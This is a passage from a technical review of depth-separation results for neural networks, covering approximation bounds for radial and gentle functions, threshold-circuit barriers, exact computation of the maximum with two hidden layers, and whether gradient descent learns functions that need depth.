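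They then showed that having many inputs is not enough to make a radial function hard for depth-2 networks to approximate. On the ball of radius 1, a depth-2 network of width exp(O(ε^(−9) log(d/ε))) can approximate any radial function with slope at most 1 to within ε at every point. For any fixed ε, this width is polynomial in d. Eldan and Shamir had conjectured that a much wider family of radial functions than their own was hard, but functions with slope at most 1 turned out to be easy at fixed accuracy.

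The reason is again about polynomials. A gentle function of distance is close to a polynomial in ‖x‖² whose degree depends on ε but not on d. The first power, ‖x‖², is a sum of d squares, each of which is a ridge function. The second power, ‖x‖⁴, also contains products such as x₁²x₂², but these too are sums of ridge functions:

x₁²x₂² = [(x₁ + x₂)⁴ + (x₁ − x₂)⁴ − 2x₁⁴ − 2x₂⁴] / 12.

This makes d² ridge functions for ‖x‖⁴, or 10,000 for 100 inputs, and a modest number of units can approximate each one. Higher powers need more, but the number is still polynomial in d for any fixed power. Safran and colleagues instead obtain the powers by averaging exponential units over random directions. This construction does not work for a rapidly oscillating target, which needs a polynomial whose degree grows with d.

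The proven width is far too large to use. A radial function with slope at most 1 on this ball varies by at most 1, so a suitable constant is never wrong by more than ½. At that accuracy, ε = ½, the width formula gives about d^512, even if the constant in the exponent is only 1. The theorem shows that the required width doesn't grow exponentially in d, but it doesn't provide a short flat list for any particular d.

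The polynomial growth also depends on keeping ε fixed. For a suitable heavy-tailed distribution, a depth-2 network needs exponential width to approximate max(0, 1 − ‖x‖), a single cone with slope 1, to an error below about 1/d⁶, or one trillionth when d = 100. If d is fixed instead, the width is polynomial in 1/ε. No bound polynomial in both d and 1/ε can hold for all gentle radial functions.

### Gentle functions on a cube

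Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, removed the restriction to radial functions but considered only inputs spread uniformly over the cube [−1, 1]^d. When d is large, a depth-2 network of width about d^O(L²/ε²) can approximate any function with slope at most L to a root-mean-square error of ε. The first-layer weights can be drawn at random before the target is known, so only the output weights need to be fitted to it.

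The proof writes the target as a sum of waves. High-frequency waves are steep, so a function with limited slope contains very little of them, and dropping them adds little error. The number of remaining waves is polynomial in d for any fixed L/ε. Each wave is a ridge function, which a combination of random ReLU units can approximate.

Hsu and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower bound, but only for networks with random first-layer weights. The hard functions in that proof are single waves, which a network can easily approximate if its first-layer weights are aligned with the wave's direction.

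Gentle functions are easier to approximate when the inputs are uniformly distributed. By a standard inequality, a function with slope 1 on the cube then has a standard deviation of at most 2/π, about 0.64, in any dimension, so a constant is already a fairly good approximation. This holds even in 100 dimensions, where opposite corners are 20 apart and the function could vary by as much as 20. A gentle function can be hard to approximate at fixed accuracy only if the inputs are distributed so that its values vary substantially.

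### A gentle target that stays hard

Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) found such a case in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, which has the same main title as the 2019 paper. Their target has constant slope on the ball of radius 1, yet a depth-2 network needs exponential width to approximate it even to a fixed error. The target is based on inner product modulo 2, which is hard for depth-2 threshold circuits with small weights.

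The network has 4d inputs. Half of them encode two strings of d bits, scaled down to fit inside the ball, with a small random shift added to each input. The target is the inner product of the strings modulo 2 and does not depend on the shifts. On its own, this function would be steep, because changing one bit moves the input by only about 1/(4√d) but can change the answer from 0 to 1.

The other 2d inputs remove the steepness. They hold a tag, which is a point in the ball of radius 0.8, and each of the 2^(2d) possible pairs of strings has a different tag. The ball has enough dimensions for all the tags to be at least 0.4 apart. Any two inputs with different target values are therefore at least a constant distance apart, so the target's slope stays bounded. The target doesn't depend on the tags, and because they are assigned to the pairs at random, they barely help a depth-2 network of moderate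 size.

It remains to show that even an approximate depth-2 network must be large. The argument for threshold circuits required the right answer on every input. Safran and colleagues get around this by replacing each pair of strings with longer random ones that have the same answer. For example, if x′ and y′ are random strings and + means bitwise addition modulo 2, then the inner product of x and y equals, modulo 2,

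(x + x′)·(y + y′) + x′·y′ + (x + x′)·y′ + x′·(y + y′).

The replacements also add random bits that leave the answer unchanged, and shuffle the positions. Averaging the network's output over many replacements evens out its errors, so the rounded average is right for every pair of strings. Once the random choices are fixed, the replacements only flip, copy and reorder bits. The first-layer weights can absorb these changes, so the averaged network still has depth 2. A threshold circuit can simulate it, so the old lower bound applies.

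By the theorem, a depth-2 network with weights up to C needs width at least exp(Ω(d)) divided by a polynomial in C to achieve a mean squared error of at most 1/400. This error limit can be raised to anything below 1/16, while a network that always outputs ½ has an error of 1/4. A depth-3 ReLU network of width 2d computes the target exactly.

Safran and colleagues compared earlier theorems by rescaling each target to slope 1 and placing most of its inputs in a ball of radius 1. After this conversion, Eldan and Shamir's bound applies only to errors of order d^(−5), where d is the input dimension, and Daniely's only to errors of order d^(−3). When d is 100, these are one part in ten billion and one in a million. The same conversion gives an error of about d^(−3/2) for the Gaussian target of 2026, while the error in the 2024 theorem does not shrink as d grows.

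The target's slope is small because the encoding places similar cases far apart. Changing a single bit of the strings replaces the whole tag, so it counts as a large change in the input. If the bits are the facts of a case, changing one fact still reverses the answer about half the time. The target is therefore less like an everyday judgment that changes gradually with the facts than its slope suggests.

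The theorem also applies only when the weights are limited, so it doesn't rule out a short flat list with weights as large as 2^d. Such a list would not take long to write down, because a weight of 2^d has only about d binary digits. Safran and colleagues reply that stable gradient descent would take exponentially many steps to reach weights of that size. This is a good reason to disregard such networks in training, but someone could construct a flat list directly, without gradient descent.

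### How the results fit together

The 2024 lower bound doesn't contradict the positive results of 2019 and 2021, because its conditions fall outside theirs. The 2019 result covers any distribution on the ball, but only radial targets, and the 2024 target isn't radial. The 2021 result, by Hsu and colleagues, covers every gentle target, but only for uniform inputs, and the 2024 inputs cluster around exponentially many separate points.

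| Result | Target | Inputs | Limit on depth-2 weights | Error | Width at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | Nearly radial, slope polynomial in d | Heavy-tailed | None | Constant | Exponential |
| *Depth Separation for Neural Networks* | sin(πd³ x·x′) | Uniform on two spheres | 2^d | Constant | Exponential |
| Safran and Shamir | 1 inside a ball, 0 outside | Heavy-tailed | None | Mean square of order 1/d⁴ | Exponential |
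| Safran and colleagues, 2019 | The cone max(0, 1 − ‖x‖) | Heavy-tailed | None | Order 1/d⁶ | Exponential |
| Safran and colleagues, 2019 | Any radial function with slope 1 | Every point of the unit ball | None | Any constant | Polynomial is enough |
| Hsu and colleagues | Any function with constant slope | Uniform on a cube | None | Any constant | Polynomial is enough |
| Safran and colleagues, 2024 | Inner product modulo 2 with tags, constant slope | Clusters in the unit ball | Less than exponential | Mean square of 1/400 | Exponential |
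| Bortolotto and colleagues | sin(4π√d ‖x‖²) | Gaussian | Less than exponential | Constant | Exponential |
| Safran, 2026 | Slope 1, values from 0 to 1 | Bounded, but exponentially far from the origin | None | Mean square of 1/24 | Exponential |

Until 2026, every exponential lower bound in this setting needed either unbounded inputs or a limit on the weights. Cutting off the tail of Eldan and Shamir's distribution does not remove the need for one of these conditions. A ReLU network with unlimited weights can grow arbitrarily fast far from the origin, so its error under the original distribution might lie entirely in the tail.

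Safran proved the first separation with bounded inputs and unlimited weights in August 2026, as the simplest case of a theorem about all depths. A depth-3 network of width O(d⁴) computes the target on d inputs, while any depth-2 network of width up to 2^d/(2d), or 26,214 units when d = 20, has a mean squared error of at least 1/24. But the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin, and shrinking them into the unit ball would make the target exponentially steep, like Telgarsky's. No one has yet proved an exponential separation of depth 3 from depth 2 at constant error, with no limit on the weights, for a target of constant slope whose inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin.

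## Separating every depth from the next, 2020 to 2026

By 2016, researchers had separated depth 3 from depth 2, and Telgarsky had separated networks of fixed depth from networks whose depth grows. For the next ten years, nobody proved an exponential separation between two fixed depths when the smaller was 3 or more. In 2020 Vardi and Shamir explained the difficulty by showing that, for reasonably well-behaved targets and inputs, separating depth 4 or more from any larger fixed depth would also settle old open problems about threshold circuits.

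### From ReLU networks to threshold circuits

Vardi and Shamir's theorem requires the target's values to be at most polynomial in the input dimension d. Nearly all inputs must lie within a polynomial distance of the origin. They also must not cluster too tightly, meaning that the probability density of any one coordinate, given the others, must usually be at most polynomial in d. Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a ball meet both requirements on the inputs.

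Suppose polynomial-width networks of some fixed depth k′ can approximate such a target to within 1/p(d) for every polynomial p, but those of a smaller depth k ≥ 4 cannot. Then some Boolean function has a polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth 3k′ + 1 but none of depth k − 2.

The proof rebuilds the deeper network in three stages. The first rounds every input to a fine grid and writes it in binary. The second performs the network's additions and multiplications in binary, using threshold gates. The third converts the binary answer back to a real number. The first and third stages together add only two layers. If a threshold circuit of depth k − 2 could perform the second stage, substituting it would give a depth-k network for the target, and no such network exists.

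The original weights might have too many digits for arithmetic of polynomial size. Vardi and Shamir therefore set up linear inequalities that keep the network's outputs on the grid nearly the same, and show that some solution uses only polynomially many digits per weight.

The network might also be so steep that rounding an input changes its output. To rule this out, the proof rounds one coordinate at a time. Telgarsky's counting rules show that a network of fixed depth and polynomial width has only polynomially many linear pieces along a single coordinate. Its output is also bounded, so any very steep piece must be short, and few inputs land on or near such pieces. For example, if the output stays between −1 and 1 and there are 1,000 pieces, those with a slope above one million have a total length of at most 0.002.

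The same construction turns a depth-k network with weights of any size into one of depth 3k + 3 with polynomial width and weights. The 2024 theorem of Safran and colleagues left open the possibility of a short flat list with enormous weights. Under the conditions above, any such list would have a nine-layer approximation with moderate weights, so allowing a few layers of intermediate results largely removes the need for enormous weights.

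Separating neural networks of depth 4 from those of a larger fixed depth would show that threshold circuits of depth 2 with unrestricted weights are weaker than deeper ones. Separating depth 5 would show the same for threshold circuits of depth 3. From depth 6 upward, the proof would also have to get past the natural proofs barrier.

The reduction does not cover separations of depth 3 from larger depths, but the target functions known in 2020 could not provide one. They depended only on the distance from the origin or on a single coordinate, in one case after a simple conversion. Vardi and Shamir proved that if a polynomial-width network of any fixed depth can approximate such a target, so can one of depth 3, provided that the input distribution is similarly simple. In the radial case, the deeper network has only polynomially many linear pieces along a ray from the origin, few enough for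 the usual depth-3 network for radial functions to reproduce.

### Functions that are gentle and computable

The 2020 theorem compares two fixed depths. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (Vardi, Reichman and colleagues, 2021) showed that the barrier also covers comparisons with networks of growing depth. It defines a benign function as one that takes d numbers between 0 and 1, gives a value between 0 and 1, has a slope at most polynomial in d, and can be computed to reasonable precision in exponential time. Most judgments someone would want to flatten presumably meet this definition.

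If some benign function could not be approximated by any polynomial-size network of depth 4, then some problem solvable in exponential time would have no polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth 2, which nobody has managed to prove. More generally, a lower bound for networks of any depth k ≥ 4 implies one for threshold circuits of depth k − 2. The argument is simpler than in 2020 because a benign function changes little when its inputs are rounded. The algorithm that computes it therefore defines a Boolean function on the rounded inputs, and a small threshold circuit of depth k − 2 for that Boolean function would give a small depth-k network approximating the original.

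Current methods therefore cannot show that a benign judgment needs more than four layers, however deep the network that learned it. This leaves open whether the judgment has a short four-layer form.

Each part of the definition excludes functions that the other allows. Telgarsky's folded function is easy to compute but exponentially steep. Vardi and colleagues show by counting that there is a function with slope 1 that no polynomial-size network of any depth can approximate accurately, if each weight has polynomially many digits. Nobody knows an algorithm for that function, and it has no small deep network to flatten.

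It is hard to prove a strong lower bound even on the total number of units. Proving that a benign function computable in polynomial time needs more than about d·log² d units at every depth would resolve another open problem, by showing that threshold circuits of linear size cannot compute everything that polynomial-time programs can. For average error, Vardi and colleagues prove a lower bound of only about d/log d units for an explicit function.

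### An exponential gap at every depth

In August 2026 Safran separated every depth from the next for targets and inputs outside these conditions. For every k ≥ 2 and d ≥ 2, there is a target with slope at most 1 and values between 0 and 1 that a network of depth k + 1 and width O(d⁴) computes exactly. Any depth-k network whose width is at most

2^d / (2d(k − 1))

has a mean squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights. The inputs come from a distribution spread evenly over 2^(d(k−1)) separate cubes.

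The construction starts with a single tent function, max(0, 1 − |x₁|), on the cube where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. A network with no hidden layer can compute only a linear function plus a constant. Its best approximation to the tent is the constant ½, with a mean squared error of 1/12.

The next step places 2^d tiny cubes inside the large one, one near each corner of a smaller cube. When the input is in a tiny cube, a new hidden layer magnifies that cube to the size of the large one, and the old network then computes the tent there. The new target contains 2^d shrunken copies of the old one, and repeating the step puts 2^d copies inside each copy. Each added layer multiplies the number of copies by 2^d, rather than by 2 as in Telgarsky's folding, so one extra layer is enough for an exponential gap.

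Each unit in a competing network's first hidden layer bends only along one hyperplane. If the tiny cubes sat exactly at the corners, a single hyperplane could pass through half of them. Safran therefore shifts each cube slightly, so that no hyperplane passes through more than d of them. The shifts are combinations of about d³ parities, each computed from the signs of a random subset of the corner's coordinates. Each parity takes 2d ReLU units, which is why the width is of order d⁴.

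A first layer with w units can then reach at most wd of the 2^d cubes. Inside every other cube, each first-layer unit is either off throughout or linear throughout. The whole layer is therefore linear there and merges into the next one, leaving a network with one layer fewer to approximate the previous target. Applying the argument k − 1 times leaves a network with no hidden layers to approximate a tent. The mean squared error is thus at least

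(1/12)·(1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1).

For d = 40 and k = 3, the theorem's width limit is 2^40/160, or about 6.9 billion units per layer.

| Width of the depth-3 network | Largest share of cubes the first layer can reach | Mean squared error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.004% | 0.083 |
| 1 billion | 3.6% | 0.077 |
| 6.9 billion | 25% | 0.047 |

The constant ½ has an error of 0.083, so a depth-3 network with a million units per layer barely improves on it. With the counts in the proof, the depth-4 network has two layers of about 29 million units each and one layer of three units. Its width is less than a hundredth of the width that the theorem rules out at depth 3. With fewer than 31 inputs, the depth-4 network is wider than the depth-3 limit, so the theorem shows no saving in width.

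### What this means for ordinary data

Shifting the corners guarantees that no hyperplane passes through more than d centres. A hyperplane may still pass very close to other centres, so the proof shrinks the tiny cubes to a width of 2^(−Ω(d³)), which is less than 2^(−63,000) for d = 40. With two rounds of copying, the tents have a slope of more than 2^128,000. Safran then stretches the input space until the slope is at most 1, which moves every input exponentially far from the origin.

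Because of that distance, the theorem does not meet the conditions of the 2020 reduction, although its target is bounded and its inputs are well spread out within their cubes. For k ≥ 4, making the distance polynomial while keeping the other properties would prove the missing theorems about threshold circuits.

No ordinary data set contains such inputs. Double precision is enough to identify which corner an input is near but not where it lies within the tiny cube, and the target depends entirely on that position. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound on the size of a flattened form for measurements of ordinary precision or for judgments that don't depend on the sixty-thousandth digit.

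Safran suggests looking next for an exponential separation of depth 4 from depth 3 with inputs at a polynomial distance. Such a separation is not known to imply a major new result about threshold circuits, so it may be within reach.

### The maximum of n numbers

ReLU networks can exactly compute any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces. The simplest question about exact computation is whether some of these functions require many layers even when width is unlimited.

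Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every continuous piecewise-linear function of n inputs is a sum of terms, each plus or minus the maximum of n + 1 linear expressions. Two hidden layers can therefore compute every function of this kind if and only if they can compute the maximum of any number of inputs.

The obvious way to compute the maximum of n numbers is a knockout tournament. One ReLU compares two numbers, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), and two more carry the value of a to the next layer. Eight numbers take three rounds and 21 units, and n numbers take log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. In 2021 Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no ReLU network of any width can compute the maximum with fewer hidden layers.

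Early results supported the conjecture. A network with one hidden layer cannot compute even max(0, x, y), because the function's graph bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin, whereas the output of each unit in a single hidden layer bends along a whole line. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved the conjecture for networks with integer weights. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert proved that networks whose weights are decimal fractions need at least log₃ n hidden layers.

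Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues refuted the conjecture in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025) by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers instead of three. They represented functions as solid shapes, where a function's value in direction x is the largest value of p·x over the points p in its shape. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex with n corners, which is a triangle for three numbers and a tetrahedron for four. Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one shape to every point of the other, and taking their maximum corresponds to forming the smallest convex shape that contains both.

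One hidden layer can produce line segments and their sums, which include parallelograms and boxes. A second layer can join two of these sums into one shape. Cutting a shape needs no extra layers, because the function for the whole equals the sum of the functions for the two parts minus the function for the cut surface. Bakaev and colleagues cut a tetrahedron into four identical pyramids with rhombic bases. A rhombus is a sum of two segments, so two hidden layers can produce each pyramid. A similar division of the four-dimensional simplex shows that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of five numbers.

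Computer searches extended this quickly. In July 2026, Rueß, Averkov and colleagues reached ten numbers in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026), and later computer-assisted work reached twelve. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found different formulas for five to eight numbers. Both groups looked for a weighted sum of terms such as

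max( max(x₁, x₂) + max(x₃, x₄), max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₂, x₅) ).

Because the maximum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, Wang and Basu could give the same weight to all terms that differ only by relabelling, and then check the formula only for inputs in decreasing order. For such inputs, max(x₂, x₅) is x₂, so they could find the weights by solving linear equations. They needed 20 equations in 131 unknowns for five numbers, but 21,953 equations in 193,623 unknowns for eight.

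### Two hidden layers are always enough

Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (October 2026) that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of any number of inputs. Every ReLU network, however deep, therefore has an exact equivalent of depth 3.

The proof builds the simplex from pyramids over boxes of any dimension, and each pyramid takes two hidden layers. A signed sum of such pyramids equals a multiple of the simplex, apart from shapes of lower dimension. Those shapes correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, so induction handles them. Brunck and colleagues give two proofs. For one, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 worked through small cases, found the patterns and proposed the main constructions. Claude also verified that proof in Lean.

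The lower bound for whole-number weights still holds, because the new networks use fractional weights. The bounds for restricted weights show that a network with two hidden layers must divide by every prime below about √n, which for 100 numbers means 2, 3, 5 and 7. The construction divides by n!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.

The theorem puts no useful limit on width. According to *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026), the general construction has a second layer of about 2^(cn²) units for some constant c. Zimmermann's more direct design reduces this to 2^O(n log n). For eight numbers, Zimmermann's formula gives 37 units in the first layer and about 497 million in the second, compared with 21 units in a three-round tournament. For 16 numbers, the second layer has about 1.6 × 10^23 units, while a four-round tournament has 45 in total.

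Smaller depth-3 networks for the maximum may exist. The lower bound Safran reports from his earlier work grows only like n², so nobody knows whether flattening a tournament to depth 3 requires exponentially many units.

Safran proved that a different function needs exponentially more units at depth 3 than at depth 4. The function has d inputs between −1 and 1, values between 0 and 1, and a slope of at most 2√d. A depth-4 network computes it with hidden layers of width O(d⁴), 2d and 1. Any depth-3 network that matches it on all these inputs needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first layer, or about 13.7 billion for d = 40. The theorem of Brunck and colleagues implies that such a depth-3 network exists.

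The proof starts from the function max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|). Near each of 2^(d−1) points on the edge of the region where this function is positive, it bends in the same way as max(0, x, y), which one hidden layer cannot reproduce. For each of these points, a depth-3 network must have a first-layer unit that bends exactly there. Otherwise the first layer would be linear around the point and could be merged into the second, leaving only one hidden layer. Safran shifts the points slightly so that no hyperplane contains more than d of them, which means each first-layer unit can bend at no more than d of the points.

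This example has no exponentially steep slopes or faraway points, but the lower bound depends on the network computing the function exactly. The function is positive only where the absolute values of the inputs add up to less than about 1, which is roughly 1/d! of the cube. If the 40 inputs are uniformly random, a network that always outputs 0 is exactly right at all but about one point in 10^48.

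## Whether trained networks compute functions that need depth, 2014 to 2026

Depth separation theorems concern what a network can compute with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. Training starts from random weights and usually changes them by gradient descent, which computes the gradient (how the average error would respond to a small change in each weight) and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. If gradient descent never finds the functions that need depth, trained networks don't compute them, and flattening a trained network may require far fewer neurons than the theorems suggest.

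### Training on a fractal

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, tested this on fractals such as the Cantor set. The Cantor set is made by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After n rounds, 2^n intervals remain, and the network must distinguish points in these intervals from points in the gaps. A network of width 10 and depth 2n + 1 can do this by folding the pieces on top of one another, much as Telgarsky's network folds its input, but a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units.

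Whether training succeeds depends on where the "no" examples lie. If many of them lie in the large gaps, a shallow network can get those right and miss only the fine detail, but if they all lie in the smallest gaps, it does barely better than chance. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that in this second case gradient descent also fails on a deep network. A network with 101 layers of 100 units is more than large enough to represent the set after 50 rounds. But with the random starting weights they assume, its gradient is exactly zero with a probability of at least 99%, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

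The reason is that the intervals left after 49 rounds have a total length of about two billionths. The network's output bends at relatively few points, and almost certainly none of them falls inside these intervals, so the output is a straight line across each one. Within each interval, the "no" examples fill the middle third and the "yes" examples fill the outer thirds. Both groups have the same centre, so a straight line has the same average over both, whatever its slope. Any change of weights that raises the average output on the "yes" examples raises it just as much on the "no" examples, and the two effects cancel. Training on random samples would move the weights a little, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that this is unlikely to help because the error is so flat almost everywhere.

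Like Telgarsky's function, this example depends on extremely fine detail, since its smallest intervals are about 10^(−24) wide. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's experiments used two-dimensional fractals with only five rounds. They trained networks on 50,000 points, half "yes" and half "no", and moved the "no" examples from coarse gaps to fine ones. The table gives the best test accuracy over widths from 10 to 400.

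| Fractal | One hidden layer, coarse detail | Five hidden layers, coarse detail | Five hidden layers, finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Cantor set in two dimensions | 74% | 99% | 78% |
| Pentaflake | 76% | 90% | 56% |
| Vicsek fractal | 68% | 86% | 59% |

The extra layers clearly help when the detail is coarse, and even a shallow network does much better than chance. Three of the four deep networks do far worse with the finest detail, although the fractals are the same. The Sierpinski triangle is the exception, perhaps because five rounds give it only 243 pieces. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured more generally that gradient-based training of a deep network will fail on any problem where shallow networks can beat chance by at most an exponentially small margin.

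### Targets that shallow networks cannot begin to approximate

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved part of the conjecture in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. They say that a class of networks weakly approximates a target if it beats the constant answer 0 by a margin that shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial. If depth-3 networks cannot weakly approximate a target even when their width is more than polynomial, then gradient descent on any model with polynomially many weights, however deep, leaves the error almost unchanged after any polynomial number of steps.

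The proof concerns the part of the gradient that depends on the target. For each weight, this part is the average, over all inputs, of the target multiplied by the rate at which the network's output changes with that weight. At a standard random initialization, the rate is a fairly smooth function of the input, and a wide enough depth-3 network can approximate any such function. If the average were noticeably nonzero, that depth-3 network would be correlated with the target and weakly approximate it. No depth-3 network does, so every component of this part of the gradient must be tiny.

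Telgarsky's function meets the condition. For a version that switches between two outputs 2^100 times, any network with ten layers of 100 units has a loss of at least 0.9999, compared with 1 for always outputting 0. A network with 100 layers can represent this function perfectly, but gradient descent from a standard initialization will not find that representation.

The theorem is useful only when there are few inputs and the target is very steep, because the "wide enough" depth-3 network has a width exponential in the number of inputs. It also assumes smooth activation functions rather than ReLU, and exact averages over the whole distribution. Malach and colleagues cite a 2020 result of Abbe and Sandon that training on one example at a time can, in principle, imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm. Ruling out success for that kind of training would therefore require unproved assumptions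 like those used in cryptography.

Statistical-query algorithms use only approximate averages over the data, never individual examples. For inputs made of bits, Malach and colleagues proved that such an algorithm can do slightly better than chance on a class of functions if and only if a kernel machine of polynomial size can. A kernel machine is a flat list of fixed items with adjustable scores. The same list does better than chance on every function in the class, though its items may themselves be complicated.

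The parity of an unknown subset of the bits fails this test. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so approximate averages give almost no information about which of the 2^n subsets is correct. A small depth-2 network can compute any of these parities, so a function can be hard to learn without needing depth. These algorithms are equally unable to learn inner product modulo 2 over an unknown set of positions, and that function does separate depth 3 from depth 2.

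Malach and colleagues conclude that shallow models can at least weakly approximate essentially any efficiently learnable target. Depth could still matter a great deal, because a flat list that is right 51% of the time cannot replace a network that is right 99% of the time. They note that their results do not cover the targets of Eldan and Shamir, Safran and Shamir, or Daniely, which depth-2 networks seem able to approximate weakly.

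### How many pieces trained networks have

Another kind of evidence comes from counting the pieces of networks that people train. Montúfar and colleagues had studied the maximum number of regions that a deep ReLU network can have. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied the average number of activation regions, each of which is a set of inputs that switch on the same units. For N units and d inputs, with N at least d, they proved that a network with random weights has on average at most (TN)^d/d! regions per unit of volume, a formula that does not include the number of layers. Here T depends on the size of the network's gradients and the spread of its biases.

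To create many regions, a unit must switch on and off many times as the network's input moves along a line, so the value fed into the unit must repeatedly cross its threshold. This requires either very large gradients or weights that fit together precisely, and random weights rarely provide either. An earlier paper by the same authors, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights of a network with exponentially many pieces, and most of the pieces disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a sufficiently small disturbance never reduces the number of regions, so weights that produce very high counts have a probability above zero, though it may be extremely small.

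The theorem applies to trained networks only if their gradients and biases stay well behaved, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. Throughout training, the network had about 96 regions along a line through the input space, or one per unit, whereas folding could have produced 32,768. They then trained a network of the same size to memorize random labels for random points in the plane, a task that benefits from complexity. It started with about 4,608 regions, and training increased the number by only a small factor.

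These results make it unlikely that ordinary training produces anything like Telgarsky's function, but they are much weaker evidence about functions of many inputs. When a network has fewer units than inputs, as in the MNIST experiment, the theorem's bound is 2^N, the number of possible on/off patterns of the units, so it restricts nothing. Inner product modulo 2 and the functions of distance used to separate depth 3 from depth 2 do not need thousands of pieces along a line, so counting pieces along lines cannot rule them out.

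### Learning a ball

Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, gave the first proof that gradient descent can learn a target on which a shallower network fails. The target is Safran and Shamir's function, which equals 1 inside a ball of radius between 1 and 2 and 0 outside it. Safran and Lee's network has one hidden layer of S-shaped units and an output unit that adds up their results and clips the total between 0 and 1. The hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, and gradient descent adjusts only the output weights. If the inputs are equally likely in every direction and meet some mild conditions, training reaches any desired accuracy with a number of units, examples and steps polynomial in the input dimension d.

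Without the final clipping, the network has depth 2, and Safran and Lee proved two limits on it. As in Safran and Shamir's theorem, its mean squared error for a heavy-tailed input distribution cannot fall below about 1/d⁴ unless its width, and so the running time, is exponential. For a bounded distribution, gradient descent needs time exponential in d or in 1/√ε, whichever is smaller, to reach an error ε below 1/400. At any fixed accuracy, this second limit grows only polynomially with d.

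The guarantee is far from practical, because the theorem requires at least 12,000⁴ units, or about 2 × 10^16, and a number of examples that grows with the cube of the number of units. Safran and Lee did not try to reduce the constants. They also say that their network does not strictly have depth 3, because no weights come after the clipped unit.

That last detail matters more for flattening than the constants do. The learned network is a flat list, like a scored checklist where any total above the maximum counts as a full pass and any total below zero counts as a clear fail. The theorem therefore shows that training can use a non-linear final step, and that the resulting judgment can be written as a flat list of polynomial length.

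### Deep quadratic functions

A stronger result came in July 2026. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, found functions that a network with about log d layers can learn from examples, while networks of any constant depth, under certain conditions, cannot even represent them. They call these deep quadratic functions. The inputs are d numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, where d is a power of two. For d = 8, one such function is

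f(x) = [ (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈)/2 + (x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈)/√2 + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ ] / √3.

Each level multiplies pairs of products from the level before. Other functions in the family pair them differently, and the learner is not given the pairing. The function's mean square is 1, and the coefficients divide it equally among the levels. With 1,024 inputs there are ten levels, so each contributes a tenth.

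For large enough d, every constant-depth network of polynomial width that meets the conditions has a root-mean-square error of at least 1/4, where always answering 0 gives an error of 1. The proof replaces each unit with a polynomial that closely matches it over the range of values the unit normally receives. Because the number of layers is fixed, these polynomials combine into one of degree far below √d. But at least a third of the target's mean square comes from products of √d or more inputs, which are uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree.

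The replacement works only if the weights are moderate and the units are smooth, which allows sigmoid units but rules out ReLUs. No layer may stretch its input by more than a factor of d^c, where c is tiny. For two hidden layers, c must be below 1/4,096, so the theorem allows layers that double their input only when d exceeds 2^4096.

Without these conditions, the functions have short flat forms. A product of k inputs is a parity, since it depends only on whether an odd number of them are −1, and k threshold units in a single layer can compute it. The products at each level together contain each of the d inputs once, so each level takes d units. For 1,024 inputs and ten levels, a weighted sum of 10,240 threshold units in a single hidden layer equals the deep quadratic function exactly. The deep form has 1,023 products, so the flat form is about ten times longer, not exponentially longer.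 The flat network violates the theorem's conditions because its units switch abruptly and many of them add up hundreds of inputs with full weight.

### How the deep learner finds them

Ren and colleagues use a nonstandard network and training procedure. Each layer receives the raw inputs and the products that the previous layer kept. The layer forms every product of at most two of these and fits the target with a weighted sum of the results. It adjusts the weights one at a time by gradient descent, in a single pass through the weights, then sets the small ones to zero and passes the products with nonzero weights to the next layer. Each layer trains on fresh examples.

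For the function of eight inputs above, the first layer finds the four pairs, the second combines them into the two products of four, and the third finds the product of all eight. With 1,024 inputs, each layer chooses from about 2.1 million candidates, whereas a direct search for products of 32 inputs would involve about 5 × 10^60. Each layer passes on a product only once, however many ways there are to form it, so duplicates do not displace the useful products. The procedure in effect writes a list with references, in which each new step multiplies two earlier results.

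The number of examples that the proof guarantees to be enough is polynomial in d but very large. For 1,024 inputs, it is about 10^36 per layer, ignoring constants, though fewer may be enough. Ren and colleagues also show how to convert the trained learner into a slightly deeper standard network that meets every condition of their lower bound except constant depth. They propose studying ordinary training of all layers at once next.

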